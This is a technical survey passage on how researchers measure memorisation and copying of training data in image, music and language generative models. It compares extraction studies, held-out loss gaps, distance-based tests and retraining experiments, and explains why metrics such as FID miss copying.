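None of these figures measures how often ordinary users of a commercial generator would receive copies. For the two large models, Nasr and colleagues chose captions whose images the models were likely to reproduce. They conclude that Imagen memorises more than Stable Diffusion, but the counts in the table only weakly support this, because the Imagen search covered only the 1,000 most duplicated images and the Stable Diffusion search went much further down the list. A separate experiment on unusual training images is a fairer comparison and supports the same conclusion, though it found only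 three copies. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 most unusual images, all of them unique in its training set, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

The CIFAR-10 models generated images without prompts, so their figures are easier to interpret. The 1,280 images are about 2.5% of the data set. Since Nasr and colleagues counted each training image only once, at least 0.12% of the samples were copies.

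Somepalli and colleagues instead drew 9,000 captions at random from a collection of 12 million images on which Stable Diffusion had trained, generated a picture from each and searched the collection for matches. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, had an SSCD similarity above 0.5. The sampling error is small, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.6% to 2.2%, but other errors are larger and run in both directions. The collection was less than 0.6% of the model's training data, and the search could not find copies of images outside it. For example, it missed the model's reproduction of Munch's *The Scream*, which was in another part of the training data. On the other hand, 0.5 is a lenient threshold, and some of the matches shared only a background with a training image.

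This difference in definition largely explains why Somepalli and colleagues found matches for one caption in 53, whereas Nasr and colleagues recovered an image from only about one in 3,200. Nasr and colleagues had selected their captions to produce copies, but they counted only near-exact copies of whole images. Surprisingly, every match in Somepalli and colleagues' experiment was with an image other than the one whose caption had produced the picture. They also generated 100,000 pictures with a model trained on ImageNet and found none that they considered an exact copy. The closest matches came from classes with little variety, such as peacocks and bananas.

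### Newer image and music models

In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) recovered training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd and Midjourney v4, using far less computation than Nasr and colleagues had needed. Many were template copies, which newer systems still produced even when their developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

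*Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models* (2025) tested models that generate images token by token. For each model, the researchers selected 5,000 ImageNet training images that looked likely to be memorised, supplied the first tokens of each and let the model complete the rest. With an SSCD threshold of 0.75, they recovered 698 images from VAR-d30, a model with 2.1 billion parameters, 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H. They recovered none from the smaller versions. Supplying part of an image makes a match easier, but the method reproduced no images from the validation set, so the supplied tokens alone do not explain the result. The counts do not measure how often the models reproduce training images when no image tokens are supplied.

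None of the recovered images matched its original token for token, so a search for identical token sequences would have found no copying. Partial matches can still reveal copying. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) used subsets of CIFAR-10 to train a model that fills in hidden tokens, and counted a sample as memorised if a large enough fraction of its tokens agreed with a training image. Copying increased as the training set shrank, both by this measure and by the ratio test. The models with the smallest training sets could restore a training image with 95% of its tokens hidden.

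The choice of representation matters at least as much in music. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), comparing spectrograms (pictures of how the frequencies in a sound change over time) detects memorisation more reliably than comparing general audio features, but few developers of music generators measure it. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues audited their own generator, MixAudio, which makes instrument tracks from reference recordings. They searched its training data with several methods and asked listeners to judge the closest matches. They also generated tracks from unseen recordings as a control.

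The study's own detector, which recognises different versions of the same piece, flagged 59 of 994 generated tracks. Of the 34 flagged tracks that came from training recordings, listeners judged 13 to be unrelated to their matches. Nineteen reproduced music whose rights holders the system had already recorded as sources, and one reproduced music whose rights holders it had not recorded. CLAP, a general audio representation, flagged 31 tracks made from training recordings, and listeners judged all of them unrelated to their matches. One unrecorded reproduction in 994 tracks is a rate of about 0.1%, but with so few tracks the true rate could be almost 0.6%.

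### Copied fragments

A search that compares whole images can miss a copied object. If a generated picture takes a car from one training photograph and a tree from another, it should count as close to both. But distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance between the two photographs cannot exceed the sum of their distances to the generated picture. Unless the photographs are similar to each other, the generated picture must be far from at least one of them.

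Somepalli and colleagues, who make this argument, also divided each image's features into chunks and scored similarity by the best match between corresponding chunks. With one of the extractors, DINO, this method had the best average rank across their ten data sets. The size of the copied fragment mattered a lot in their tests with artificial copies. SSCD's average precision was 99.9% when half of the original image remained and a diffusion model had filled in the rest, but only about 66% when the copy was a single object or background pasted into another picture, often after flipping or recolouring. *Results and Findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* likewise reports that heavy crops and pictures pasted onto unrelated images were among the hardest copies to detect.

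Models often copy fragments of training images. When Somepalli and colleagues added "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt, Stable Diffusion drew one particular sofa from its training data about 20% of the time. To identify template copies, Webster had to find the matching training image and mask out the parts that differ. If the pieces being compared are too small, a match no longer shows copying, because a picture assembled from small patches of many training images can be new as a whole.

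### Looking for repeats among the samples

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, devised a test that measures the diversity of images from generative adversarial networks (GANs) without needing the training set. In a GAN, one network generates images and a second learns to tell them from real ones. The test relies on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, although there are 365 possible dates. Similarly, if a model draws with equal probability from N images, a batch of about 1.2√N samples has an even chance of containing a repeat. Arora and Zhang pick out the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, check them by eye for duplicates, and repeat with new batches. If batches of size s contain duplicates about half the time, they estimate that the model can produce roughly s² different images.

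For two GANs trained on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, a batch of 400 was enough to find a duplicate, which suggests that each could produce at most 160,000 different faces. A third GAN needed batches of 1,000, suggesting about a million. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, 50 pictures of cars or frogs were enough. The training images nearest to the duplicates looked quite different from them, so this GAN produced too little variety even though it had not copied its training data, and a search of the training set would not have revealed the problem.

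The test can also detect a model that only reproduces its training set. A model that followed the empirical optimum on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would probably repeat an image within about 260 samples. But if only 1% of a model's samples were copies, spread evenly over the training set, it would need about 26,000 samples to be likely to produce two copies of the same image.

*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) points out that the birthday calculation assumes that every image is equally likely. If a model produced one picture 10% of the time and otherwise never repeated itself, a batch of 20 would have a 61% chance of containing a duplicate, and the test would estimate that the model could produce a few hundred distinct images. Arora and Zhang acknowledge this case but consider such an imbalance a failure in its own right. They could not apply the test to variational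 autoencoders because the faces these models generated were too blurred to judge whether two were the same.

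## Using held-out data, and the metrics that fail to detect copying

Besides calibrating a similarity threshold, an auditor can use held-out data to compare the model's loss on training and held-out examples, measure how far its samples lie from each set, or test whether the samples lie closer to the training set than new data would. These comparisons can show that a model depends on its particular training examples, which it can do without outputting copies. FID, the most widely used score, does not detect copying even when a model outputs only copies.

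### The gap between training and held-out loss

Suppose the training set is again −1 and +1, drawn from a standard bell curve, and the auditor has held out a third value, 0.5. At noise level 0.1, the empirical optimum returns almost exactly +1 for any likely noisy version of 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25 on the held-out value and almost zero on the training values. The best denoiser for the bell curve has a squared error of about 0.01 on all three. A wide gap between training and held-out loss is therefore a sign that a denoiser has moved towards the empirical optimum.

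Kaiser and Kollmann measured this gap at each noise level as the difference between the held-out and training errors, divided by the training error. They tested two established families of image models, EDM on CIFAR images and EDM2 on ImageNet. The gap was widest at intermediate noise levels and dropped sharply on either side. At high noise, a denoiser can do little better than return the average of its training images, so its error is about equally large on every image. At low noise, a real network returns something close to its input, which is nearly clean for both training and held-out images. Averaging over all noise levels can therefore hide much of the gap.

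They also retrained EDM on CIFAR-10 with the images sorted into more and more classes. The gap widened as the number of images per class fell, as the formula for the optimum would suggest, since it then averages over fewer training examples.

### Why FID misses copying

Calculating these losses requires the denoiser itself, whereas FID requires only samples. FID compares the samples with a reference set only as a whole, by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the features of each set. Its square root is a true distance between the two Gaussians, so it obeys the triangle inequality. The samples' distances to the training set and to the held-out set can therefore differ by no more than the distance between those two sets, which is small when both are large samples from the same source.

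If a model replays its training set, its distance to that set is zero, and its distance to the held-out set is the small distance between the two sets. A perfect model would score about the same against the held-out set, because its samples, like the training set, would be a fresh draw from the data distribution. Calculating FID against held-out images therefore doesn't reliably detect copying. Jiralerspong and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10, where their copycat model got a better FID against the test set than the best real models.

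Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta showed in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2020) that the failure doesn't depend on images or on the choice of features. They used points in the plane that form two crescents, and a model that picks a training point at random and adds Gaussian noise. Reducing the noise below its best value turned a good model into one that copies its training data, but the Fréchet distance, the calculation behind FID, hardly changed. Precision and recall, which measure sample quality and variety separately, hardly changed either.

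### Marion and Wu's experiment on CIFAR-10

Marion and Wu tracked losses, distances and copying over the same training runs. They trained U-Nets, the convolutional networks that many diffusion models use as denoisers, with 3, 8, 26, 93 or 201 million parameters. The training sets were the first 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 images of CIFAR-10. They also varied the batch size (the number of images in each training step) from 16 to 128, and the learning rate, which scales each update, from 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴. It was hard to find a set-up that produced reasonable pictures and began to copy within a practical training time, because very small sets give poor pictures and large ones delay copying for too long.

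Throughout training, they recorded the proportion of samples that SSCD identified as copies. They also recorded the loss, the FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance, each on training images and on 5,120 test images. The sliced Wasserstein distance is calculated by projecting two sets of image features onto many lines, measuring how far the points of one set would have to move along each line to match the other, and averaging the results.

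Earlier theory suggested that the two losses would fall together until memorisation began and then separate, and that the distances to the training and test images would do the same. The losses did separate, but the distances stayed almost equal throughout, even as the model went from generating new images to generating near-copies. Both distances also fell, rose and fell again.

In the middle of training, the model had a low training loss but generated images whose distribution was far from those of both the training and test sets. Classical double descent doesn't explain this, because it would make the training and test distances diverge. Marion and Wu considered whether the network learns to denoise at some noise levels before others, but found no meaningful pattern when they separated the loss by noise level. They noticed the same rise and fall in another group's FID curves for photographs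 of faces, but not in their own similar experiments on ImageNet, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

A falling FID late in training could mean that the model has begun to copy. To avoid counting this as an improvement, Marion and Wu measured each model's best fidelity by the lowest sliced Wasserstein distance it reached before memorisation began. Increasing the number of training images, n, improved this fidelity and delayed memorisation roughly in proportion to n. Larger networks also improved it, but they began to memorise sooner. Fidelity therefore depends on more than the ratio of model size to n, because raising that ratio by enlarging the network improved fidelity, while raising it by removing data worsened it. Smaller batches and higher learning rates improved fidelity too. Batch size made little difference to how many images the network processed before it began to memorise.

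These findings all come from one type of network and images 32 pixels wide, and Marion and Wu acknowledge that some may not carry over to larger systems. The near-equality of the distances is the most likely to carry over, because it follows from the triangle inequality.

### What the held-out loss can and cannot show

Marion and Wu say the held-out loss can detect memorisation but is a poor guide to how good the images look. Classifier-free guidance, for example, strengthens the influence of the prompt or class label during generation. This makes pictures look better but worsens the likelihood, a measure of how probable the model makes real images. Developers therefore tend to judge quality by FID, which can't detect copying. Marion and Wu date the start of memorisation from the point where the training and held-out losses separate, so only the SSCD copy rate provides an independent check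 in their experiment.

The held-out loss can also fail to reveal the start of copying. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained U-Nets on separate sets of 1,024 small greyscale photographs of faces and generated images from the same starting noise. As training went on, the models' images first became more alike. Then, while the held-out loss was still falling, they became less alike, and some came to resemble photographs in their own model's training set. The nearest-neighbour ratio test counted fewer than one sample in a thousand as a copy.

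A model's held-out loss can improve while the model comes to depend more on its particular training examples, because the loss is an average and doesn't show where the improvement came from. Developers often stop training when this loss is lowest. Garnier-Brun and colleagues conclude that stopping then may not be enough when the training data are private, though they observed a drift towards the training set, not the release of whole photographs.

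### The data-copying test

Meehan and colleagues proposed a test that compares generated samples with held-out examples directly. It uses the distance from each generated sample to its nearest training example, and the same distance for each held-out example. If the model has learned the data distribution, neither group should be systematically closer to the training set. Here is an invented case with four of each, sorted by distance:

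| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Source | generated | generated | held-out | generated | held-out | held-out | generated | held-out |

The test pairs every generated sample with every held-out example and counts the pairs in which the generated sample is further from the training set. The samples at 0.1 and 0.2 are further away than none of the held-out examples, the one at 0.6 is further than one of them, and the one at 1.0 is further than three. The count U is therefore 4 out of 16 pairs, where a model that had not copied would average 8. With m generated samples and h held-out examples, the standardised score is

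z = (U − mh/2) / √(mh(m + h + 1)/12)

A strongly negative score suggests copying, and a strongly positive one suggests that the samples are too far from the data. Here z is −1.2, which could easily be chance. With 40 of each and the same proportion of pairs, z would be −3.8, which chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tests.

A model might copy in one region and produce poor samples in another, so that the two errors cancel. Meehan and colleagues therefore group the training data into clusters, calculate a score within each and take a weighted average, which they call C_T. In a model of handwritten digits, one cluster scored −8.5 and another +3.3. But clustering doesn't always isolate the copied region. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) gives an example with crescent-shaped data in which the copying averages out, and proposes a method guaranteed to find it given enough data.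 Small held-out sets also limit the number of clusters. For BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, Meehan and colleagues had 50 held-out images per class and could use only three clusters.

BigGAN's C_T was well below zero at most settings of its truncation threshold. A low threshold excludes unusual random inputs, which makes the pictures more typical and less varied. Meehan and colleagues took the negative scores as evidence of copying, but there is another explanation.

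### Close to the training set without copying

If a model draws only typical dogs, its pictures will be close to many training photographs. Held-out photographs include unusual dogs with no close neighbour in the training set. On average, the generated pictures will therefore be closer to the training set than the held-out photographs are, but they will also be closer to any other set of dog photographs.

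In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) tried the data-copying test, where more negative scores indicate copying more strongly, with 200 training and 200 held-out points from a ten-dimensional bell curve. A model that never used the training points, but drew from a curve 30% narrower, scored −9.8. A model that copied a fifth of its samples from the training set scored only −3.7. The test also wrongly indicated copying in ten of 24 image generators that copied little or nothing.

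Their alternative is a swap test. The auditor combines equal numbers of training and held-out images and calculates how much more the samples resemble the training images than the held-out ones. The auditor then repeats the calculation many times, randomly relabelling the images each time. If the true labels give a larger value than almost all the random ones, the auditor concludes that the samples depend on the training set. A model that only draws typical dogs passes, because its pictures are about equally close to both sets. The false-alarm rate is exact if the held-out images were chosen at random from the same pool as the training images.

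Even with correct error rates, a test can detect dependence where there is no copying. The swap test still gave a positive result for seven of the 24 generators that did not copy when it used the share of samples whose nearest real image was a training image. It gave no positive results for those 24 when it counted only near-duplicates, meaning samples within a quarter of the typical spacing between real images. Both versions detected all four generators that copied.

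Counting near-duplicates also made the test more sensitive. When Majhi and Bagchi planted copies among 500 samples, the test detected copying in every trial with ten copies (2%), whereas the nearest-image version needed about fifty. The CIFAR-10 models in Carlini and colleagues' *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* copied at a rate of at least 0.12%. At 0.12%, a batch of 500 would contain less than one copy on average, so an audit of such a model needs far more samples.

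No random split exists for Stable Diffusion, so Majhi and Bagchi used other captions as controls for 61 images the model was already known to reproduce. For each image, they generated pictures from prompts known to trigger it, took the median SSCD similarity to the original and compared this with the same figure for images the model had not memorised. The audit confirmed 36 of the 61 while limiting the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. Using the highest similarity instead of the median, with equal numbers of pictures per image, confirmed about 46, because the model reproduced some images only occasionally. Comparing each picture's similarity to its own original with its similarity to random images instead produced 596 false discoveries among 2,365 controls, because a caption describes its own image better than a random one.

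### Authenticity and feature likelihood divergence

Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, proposed a rule that judges each sample separately, without held-out data. A sample is "unauthentic" if it is closer to its nearest training example than that example is to any other training example. They applied the rule to the entries in a 2020 competition to generate artificial intensive-care records. The winning entry, which had simply added noise to the real records, scored among the least authentic.

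The rule also rejects many samples that aren't copies. If training examples are spread uniformly at random along a line, a new draw from the same source fails two-thirds of the time, because that is how often a point and its nearest neighbour are each other's nearest neighbours. This proportion changes with the dimension and shape of the data, so the percentage of authentic samples doesn't directly measure how much a model has copied.

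Jiralerspong and colleagues designed feature likelihood divergence (FLD) to combine novelty, fidelity and diversity in one score. FLD converts all images to features and centres a Gaussian on each generated sample. It then adjusts the width of each Gaussian to make the training images as probable as possible. If a sample copies a training image, its Gaussian shrinks almost to a point on that image and covers no held-out images. The score reflects how improbable the held-out images are under all the Gaussians together, so copying makes it worse. The difference between the scores for training and held-out images separately measures overfitting.

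A test of the FLD gap gradually replaced samples from a strong CIFAR-10 model with altered copies of training images, such as blurred or cropped ones. Only the FLD gap consistently detected the copying under every alteration. C_T failed on the largest alterations, authenticity detected only some of the copies, and the difference between training and test FID was small and erratic. The overall FLD score is less useful for detecting copying because it responded most to poor image quality, then to lack of variety, and least to copying unless every sample was a copy.

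### Checking the metrics against real copies

Planted copies are easier to detect than the copies a working model occasionally produces. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models across four data sets, and used Carlini and colleagues' calibrated distance to search for pixel-level copies of training images. They found copies from most of the CIFAR-10 models, but no conclusive evidence of copies from the models trained on ImageNet, faces or bedrooms.

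They then compared the copy rates of the CIFAR-10 models with three metrics: authenticity, C_T and the percentage of overfitted bumps in an early version of FLD. For most choices of features, C_T moved in the right direction as copying increased. The other two metrics were inconsistent. They also recalculated C_T and authenticity using test images that the models had never seen in place of the training set. The scores barely changed, so most of what they measured could not have been memorisation. Stein and colleagues suggest that C_T mainly responds to a loss of variety, and authenticity to image quality. Majhi and Bagchi's later result agrees with the suggestion about C_T.

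All three metrics worked in a controlled experiment in which every sample moved closer to the training set, but they failed when copies were a small part of the output and the models also differed in other ways. Stein and colleagues did not test the FLD gap, but it also calls for cautious interpretation. In Jiralerspong and colleagues' results, the ImageNet model with the best FLD also had the widest gap, although Stein and colleagues had found no conclusive pixel-level copies among its samples. Stein and colleagues recommend searching for copies directly, despite the labour and tuning this requires.

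| Test | What it needs | What it detects | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search with a calibrated distance | Samples and the training set | Individual near-copies | Copied fragments, and copies too rare to appear in the batch |
| Gap between training and held-out loss | The denoiser and both sets | A denoiser that fits its training examples more closely than new ones | Whether any sample is a copy |
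| FID or sliced Wasserstein distance | Samples and a reference set | Poor quality and missing variety | Copying, even of the whole training set |
| Data-copying test (C_T) | Samples and both sets | Samples unusually close to the training set | Copying in small regions; confuses typical samples with copies |
| Swap test with a near-duplicate count | Samples and a random split of real data | Near-copies, with a known false-alarm rate | Rare copies and loose resemblance |
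| Authenticity | Samples and the training set | Noisy copies of individual records | Confuses many new samples with copies |
| FLD gap | Samples, both sets and a feature network | Widespread copying, including altered copies | May confuse closeness to the training set with copying |

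## Retraining on different data to see what changes

All of these tests examine a model after training. An auditor who can also retrain the model can check directly whether its output depends on which examples the training set contained. If retraining on another sample from the same source produces different images, the model has learned details specific to its training sample as well as features of the source.

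In the earlier two-number example, the training set was −1 and +1, and a sample that started at 0.2 with noise level 1 ended at +1 under the empirical optimum. If the two draws had been −0.4 and 1.6 instead, the same start would have ended at −0.4. A model that had learned the standard bell curve would take the sample to 0.14 with either training set.

### Two denoisers with no training images in common

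In *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues ran this comparison on celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset. They shrank the pictures to 80 × 80 pixels, removed near-duplicates, and drew two sets of n pictures with none in common. They trained a U-Net with 7.6 million parameters on each set, then had both networks generate images from the same starting noise. They did this with n at each power of ten from 1 to 100,000, making 1,000 passes through the training set each time.

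With up to 100 pictures per set, each network returned near-copies of pictures in its own set, so the same noise led to two different photographs. With 1,000, the output still resembled a training picture, but parts of it were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face, which no longer resembled the pictures in either set. If the networks had followed the empirical optimum, their outputs would have differed at every set size, because the two sets had no pictures in common. Each picture appeared equally often in training regardless of set size, so less repetition in the larger sets can't explain the change.

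Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured the agreement by the cosine similarity between the two networks' images, reported as histograms. As n grew, this similarity rose towards 1, while the similarity between each generated image and its closest training image fell. The second measurement is necessary because portraits all look somewhat alike, so a high similarity between two generated faces would mean little without a comparison.

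The result held for photographs of bedrooms, and for a plain convolutional network with only 700,000 parameters. Larger images needed more training data, but the amount needed grew more slowly than the image size. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the agreement to the networks' bias towards wave-like patterns that follow the contours of an image.

The agreement was not perfect even at 100,000. From some starting points, the two networks followed the same path until about halfway through generation, then produced different faces. A small difference between two denoisers can determine which face emerges after that point, so different outputs don't prove that either network has copied anything.

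Comparing the denoisers on the same noisy image, instead of comparing finished pictures, avoids this problem. Garnier-Brun and colleagues did this with their networks trained on separate sets of 1,024 faces. Early in training, the networks disagreed equally about noisy versions of training pictures and of new ones. Later they disagreed more about one kind than the other, and the difference was clear by the time the held-out loss reached its minimum. Forks in the generation path can't produce this difference, so it is better evidence that the denoisers depended on their particular training pictures.

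The test also assumes that two networks trained on the same data would agree, which is largely true of diffusion models. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) reports that models trained independently on CIFAR-10 turn the same noise into nearly indistinguishable images. The assumption fails for other kinds of model. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) explain that a GAN can rotate its space of random inputs without changing the distribution of its images, so two equally good GANs can produce unrelated pictures from the same input. A language model has no single starting noise to hold fixed.

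### How much the mean and covariance explain

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with U-Nets and diffusion transformers on several image collections, using sets of 300 to 30,000 images. With up to 1,000 images, the models mostly reproduced their training data. With 3,000 or more, the generated images were no closer to a model's own training set than to the other model's set, which served as held-out data. But they trained every model for 50,000 steps, so each image in the largest sets appeared a hundredth as often as one in the smallest. Unlike Kadkhodaie and colleagues' experiment, this one doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of less repetition.

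They then asked how much of the agreement a very simple model could predict. The best linear denoiser uses only the mean μ and covariance Σ of the training images:

D(y) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(y − μ)

Here I is the identity matrix. This denoiser keeps most of the input in directions where the images vary a lot compared with the noise, and shrinks it towards the mean in the other directions. Two random sets of 30,000 faces have almost the same mean and covariance, so their linear denoisers generate almost identical images. These images also looked similar to those from the deep networks.

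To test whether the shared statistics were necessary, Wang and colleagues split the faces into two sets with different means or variances along one of the main directions in which faces vary. Networks trained on these sets agreed much less. Still, the linear model leaves a lot unexplained. Images closer to its prediction were only slightly more consistent between networks (a correlation of 0.24), and the deep networks disagreed far more than the linear theory predicted.

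In their experiments, more data mainly improved agreement between the networks along the directions of greatest variance, which in photographs are coarse patterns of light and dark. On finer patterns, agreement stayed the same or got worse over the range they tested. Coarse patterns contribute most of the pixel values, so two images can have a high cosine similarity and still differ in their details.

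### Agreement without the main factor

Maillard and Goldt studied a model simple enough to solve exactly. Their data have d dimensions and follow a bell curve with variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + β. This direction stands for the main hidden factor in the data, such as the lighting in a set of photographs. The model estimates the covariance from n examples and multiplies a random noise vector z by its square root to generate a sample. They train two such models on independent sets and define three overlaps, each between 0 and 1:

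- m, for memorisation, is the largest absolute cosine similarity between a generated sample and any training example, averaged over z.
- q, for agreement, is the absolute cosine similarity between the samples that the two models generate from the same z, averaged over z.
- Q, for recovery of the main factor, is the absolute cosine similarity between the two models' directions of greatest variance.

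When d is large, m starts at 1 for a single training example and falls roughly as √(2 ln n / n), to about 0.3 for 100 examples, so it becomes small while n is still tiny compared with d. This is a weak form of memorisation, because a linear model trained on two or more examples generates blends of them rather than copies. Wang and colleagues say that linear denoisers cannot memorise individual examples.

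Agreement rises gradually with the ratio n/d. A model trained on a finite sample overestimates some variances and underestimates others. The agreement q is the square of the average of √λ, where λ ranges over the d variances that the model learns along its own principal directions. As n/d grows, the learned variances approach 1, and so does q. The main factor hardly affects this average because it is only one of d directions.

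Q, by contrast, stays at zero until n/d reaches 1/β², then begins to rise. With n examples, chance alone produces directions in which the sample variance is as high as (1 + √(d/n))². The main factor stands out from these only if β > √(d/n), which is equivalent to n/d > 1/β². If β = 0.5 and n/d = 4, for example, the true variance along the main factor is 1.5, but chance produces directions with a sample variance of up to 2.25. Each model therefore learns a direction that reflects its own sample, and the two directions are unrelated.

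Above the threshold, Q = (β²n/d − 1) / (β(1 + βn/d)). The formulas give the following values when the model uses no regularisation, which would add a constant to every variance:

| n/d | Agreement q | Q for a weak factor (β = 0.5) | Q for a strong factor (β = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

At n/d = 4, the two models already agree at 0.94, but neither has found the weak factor, which is only at the threshold of recovery. When the factor is strong, the models have begun to recover it by n/d = 0.25, while their samples still look very different. Agreement at a given n/d is the same for weak and strong factors, so we can't use it to determine whether the models have found the factor.

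Maillard and Goldt connect q and Q to two measures of the distance between the learned and the true distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence adds up errors over all d directions, so one missed direction barely changes it. They prove that it is at least −(d/2) ln q, and that it shrinks in step with 1 − q as q approaches 1. In 1,000 dimensions, even an agreement of q = 0.94 implies a divergence of at least 33 nats, and someone who knew both distributions could almost always tell which one a single sample came from. The maximum-sliced distance measures the difference along the direction in which the two distributions differ most. It falls as Q approaches 1, once the main factor is strong enough to dominate it. A scientist who wants to know what drives the variation in the data would care more about this second distance.

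### The same check on photographs

Q is not useful for photographs because a few coarse patterns account for most of the variance in any collection of them, so the strongest patterns of two models match after very few examples. Maillard and Goldt therefore split each image into waves of different frequencies, rescaled every frequency to the same variance, and measured the overlap between the two models' strongest remaining patterns of correlation. They call this overlap Q*.

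As a control, they shifted every wave in every CelebA image by a random amount. This destroys the shapes in the images but keeps the strength of each frequency. For linear models fitted to the scrambled images, Q* stayed close to zero, while q and Q were the same as for real faces, so the models agreed just as well when the images contained no faces.

They then trained U-Nets on disjoint sets of CelebA images of increasing size, with four runs per size, and calculated the overlaps from the generated images. Q* rose sharply at a certain amount of data, as it had for the linear models, rather than following q. They found the same pattern in the images that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated for the original experiment. The trained networks therefore also learn to agree with each other and learn the strongest correlations in two separate steps. The formula n/d = 1/β² doesn't carry over,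 because photographs don't follow a bell curve and don't have one isolated main factor.

### Models that share an error

Both q and Q compare two models with each other, not with the data distribution. In the linear model this makes little difference, because the two models' errors are independent. But two deep networks can make the same error as each other. As an extreme example, two networks that always returned the average of their training images would agree almost perfectly.

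Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of this. With 3,000 training pictures, both networks generated faces that were too smooth and too close to the average face. Their theory predicts this, because estimates from any sample of that size shrink the weaker patterns of variation too much. The bias disappeared at about 30,000 pictures. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026) report in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* that even networks with different architectures generate nearly the same images early in training.

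Maillard and Goldt warn that two models can also agree because both miss the same part of the data distribution. In that case, q no longer indicates how far the models are from the true distribution.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as low variance, meaning that the learned function hardly changes when the training set does, and they note that this doesn't measure bias. They take the quality of the generated faces as a sign that the bias is small, but acknowledge that good-looking images don't guarantee it. Their experiment is very strong evidence that the networks did not memorise their 100,000 pictures, but much weaker evidence that they learned the correct distribution of faces.

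### Leaving out one example

Comparing two whole training sets could easily miss a model that has memorised five pictures out of 100,000, because few starting points lead to those five. To find out about one particular example, an auditor can train models with and without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of an example x as

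mem(x) = (average of M(x) over models trained with x) − (average of M(x) over models trained without x)

where M(x) measures how well a model performs on x. For a language model, they give it the real text up to each point and count how often its most probable next token is the correct one. The subtraction removes the difficulty with short or formulaic text, because the score is zero if models do equally well on a text that was not in their training set.

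In a collection of news articles, the highest scores went to unusual texts, such as a report printed entirely in capitals (0.65) and a recipe (0.58). An article about a specific event, a student's suspension from a Texas school, scored 0.28. An automatically written notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because the collection contained many nearly identical notices with different companies and prices. Very difficult texts also scored low, because even the models trained on them had not learned them well.

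The low score for repeated text is correct by this definition, but it can mislead an auditor who is worried about copying. If a passage occurs 1,000 times in the training data, removing one copy makes almost no difference, so the passage scores close to zero. The model may still be able to reproduce it word for word, which counts as memorisation under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition. To detect this, an auditor has to leave out all the copies together.

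### A version for probability densities

van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, adapted the idea to models that assign a probability density to every possible example. Their leave-one-out score is

M(i) = log P(aᵢ | full training set) − log P(aᵢ | training set without aᵢ)

where P is averaged over repeated training runs. A score of 10 means that including the example makes its density about 22,000 times higher. In the two-number example, a sampler that follows the empirical optimum and stops at noise level 0.1 generates values in two narrow peaks around −1 and +1. Without +1 in the training set, it would have only the peak at −1, and the density at +1 would be practically zero. The score for +1 is therefore very high, at about 199.

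They applied the score to variational autoencoders, which generate images from a small set of random numbers. On CIFAR-10, scores ranged from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97. Many high-scoring images looked ordinary. On CelebA, more than half of the highest-scoring 5% of images had a typical density when they were in the training set, so a search for outliers in the trained model would not have found them.

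The score also revealed memorisation where the gap between training and held-out loss did not. On handwritten digits, a low learning rate removed the gap, but some images still had high scores. For one image, the log density was −178 when it was left out of training and −97 when it was included, which is about average for its digit. The scores had little correlation with a test based on distances to the nearest generated sample, which measures something different. A density can rise by a factor of 22,000 and still be so low that the model will never generate the image, so a high score doesn't show that anyone could extract a copy.

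Training with differential privacy limits the score in advance. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing any one example changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Van den Burg and Williams show that no example can then have a score above ε. The reverse doesn't hold, because low scores on one training set don't guarantee privacy on others.

### The cost of retraining

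The leave-one-out definition, taken literally, requires training at least one new model for every example. Zhang and colleagues used about two million documents from each of three collections, so they would have needed about two million training runs per collection. Instead, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300, so they could score every document using the same 400 models.

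van den Burg and Williams divided the training set at random into ten parts and trained ten models, leaving out a different part each time. They repeated this with ten different divisions, for a total of 100 models. Each example was absent from ten of them and present in 90.

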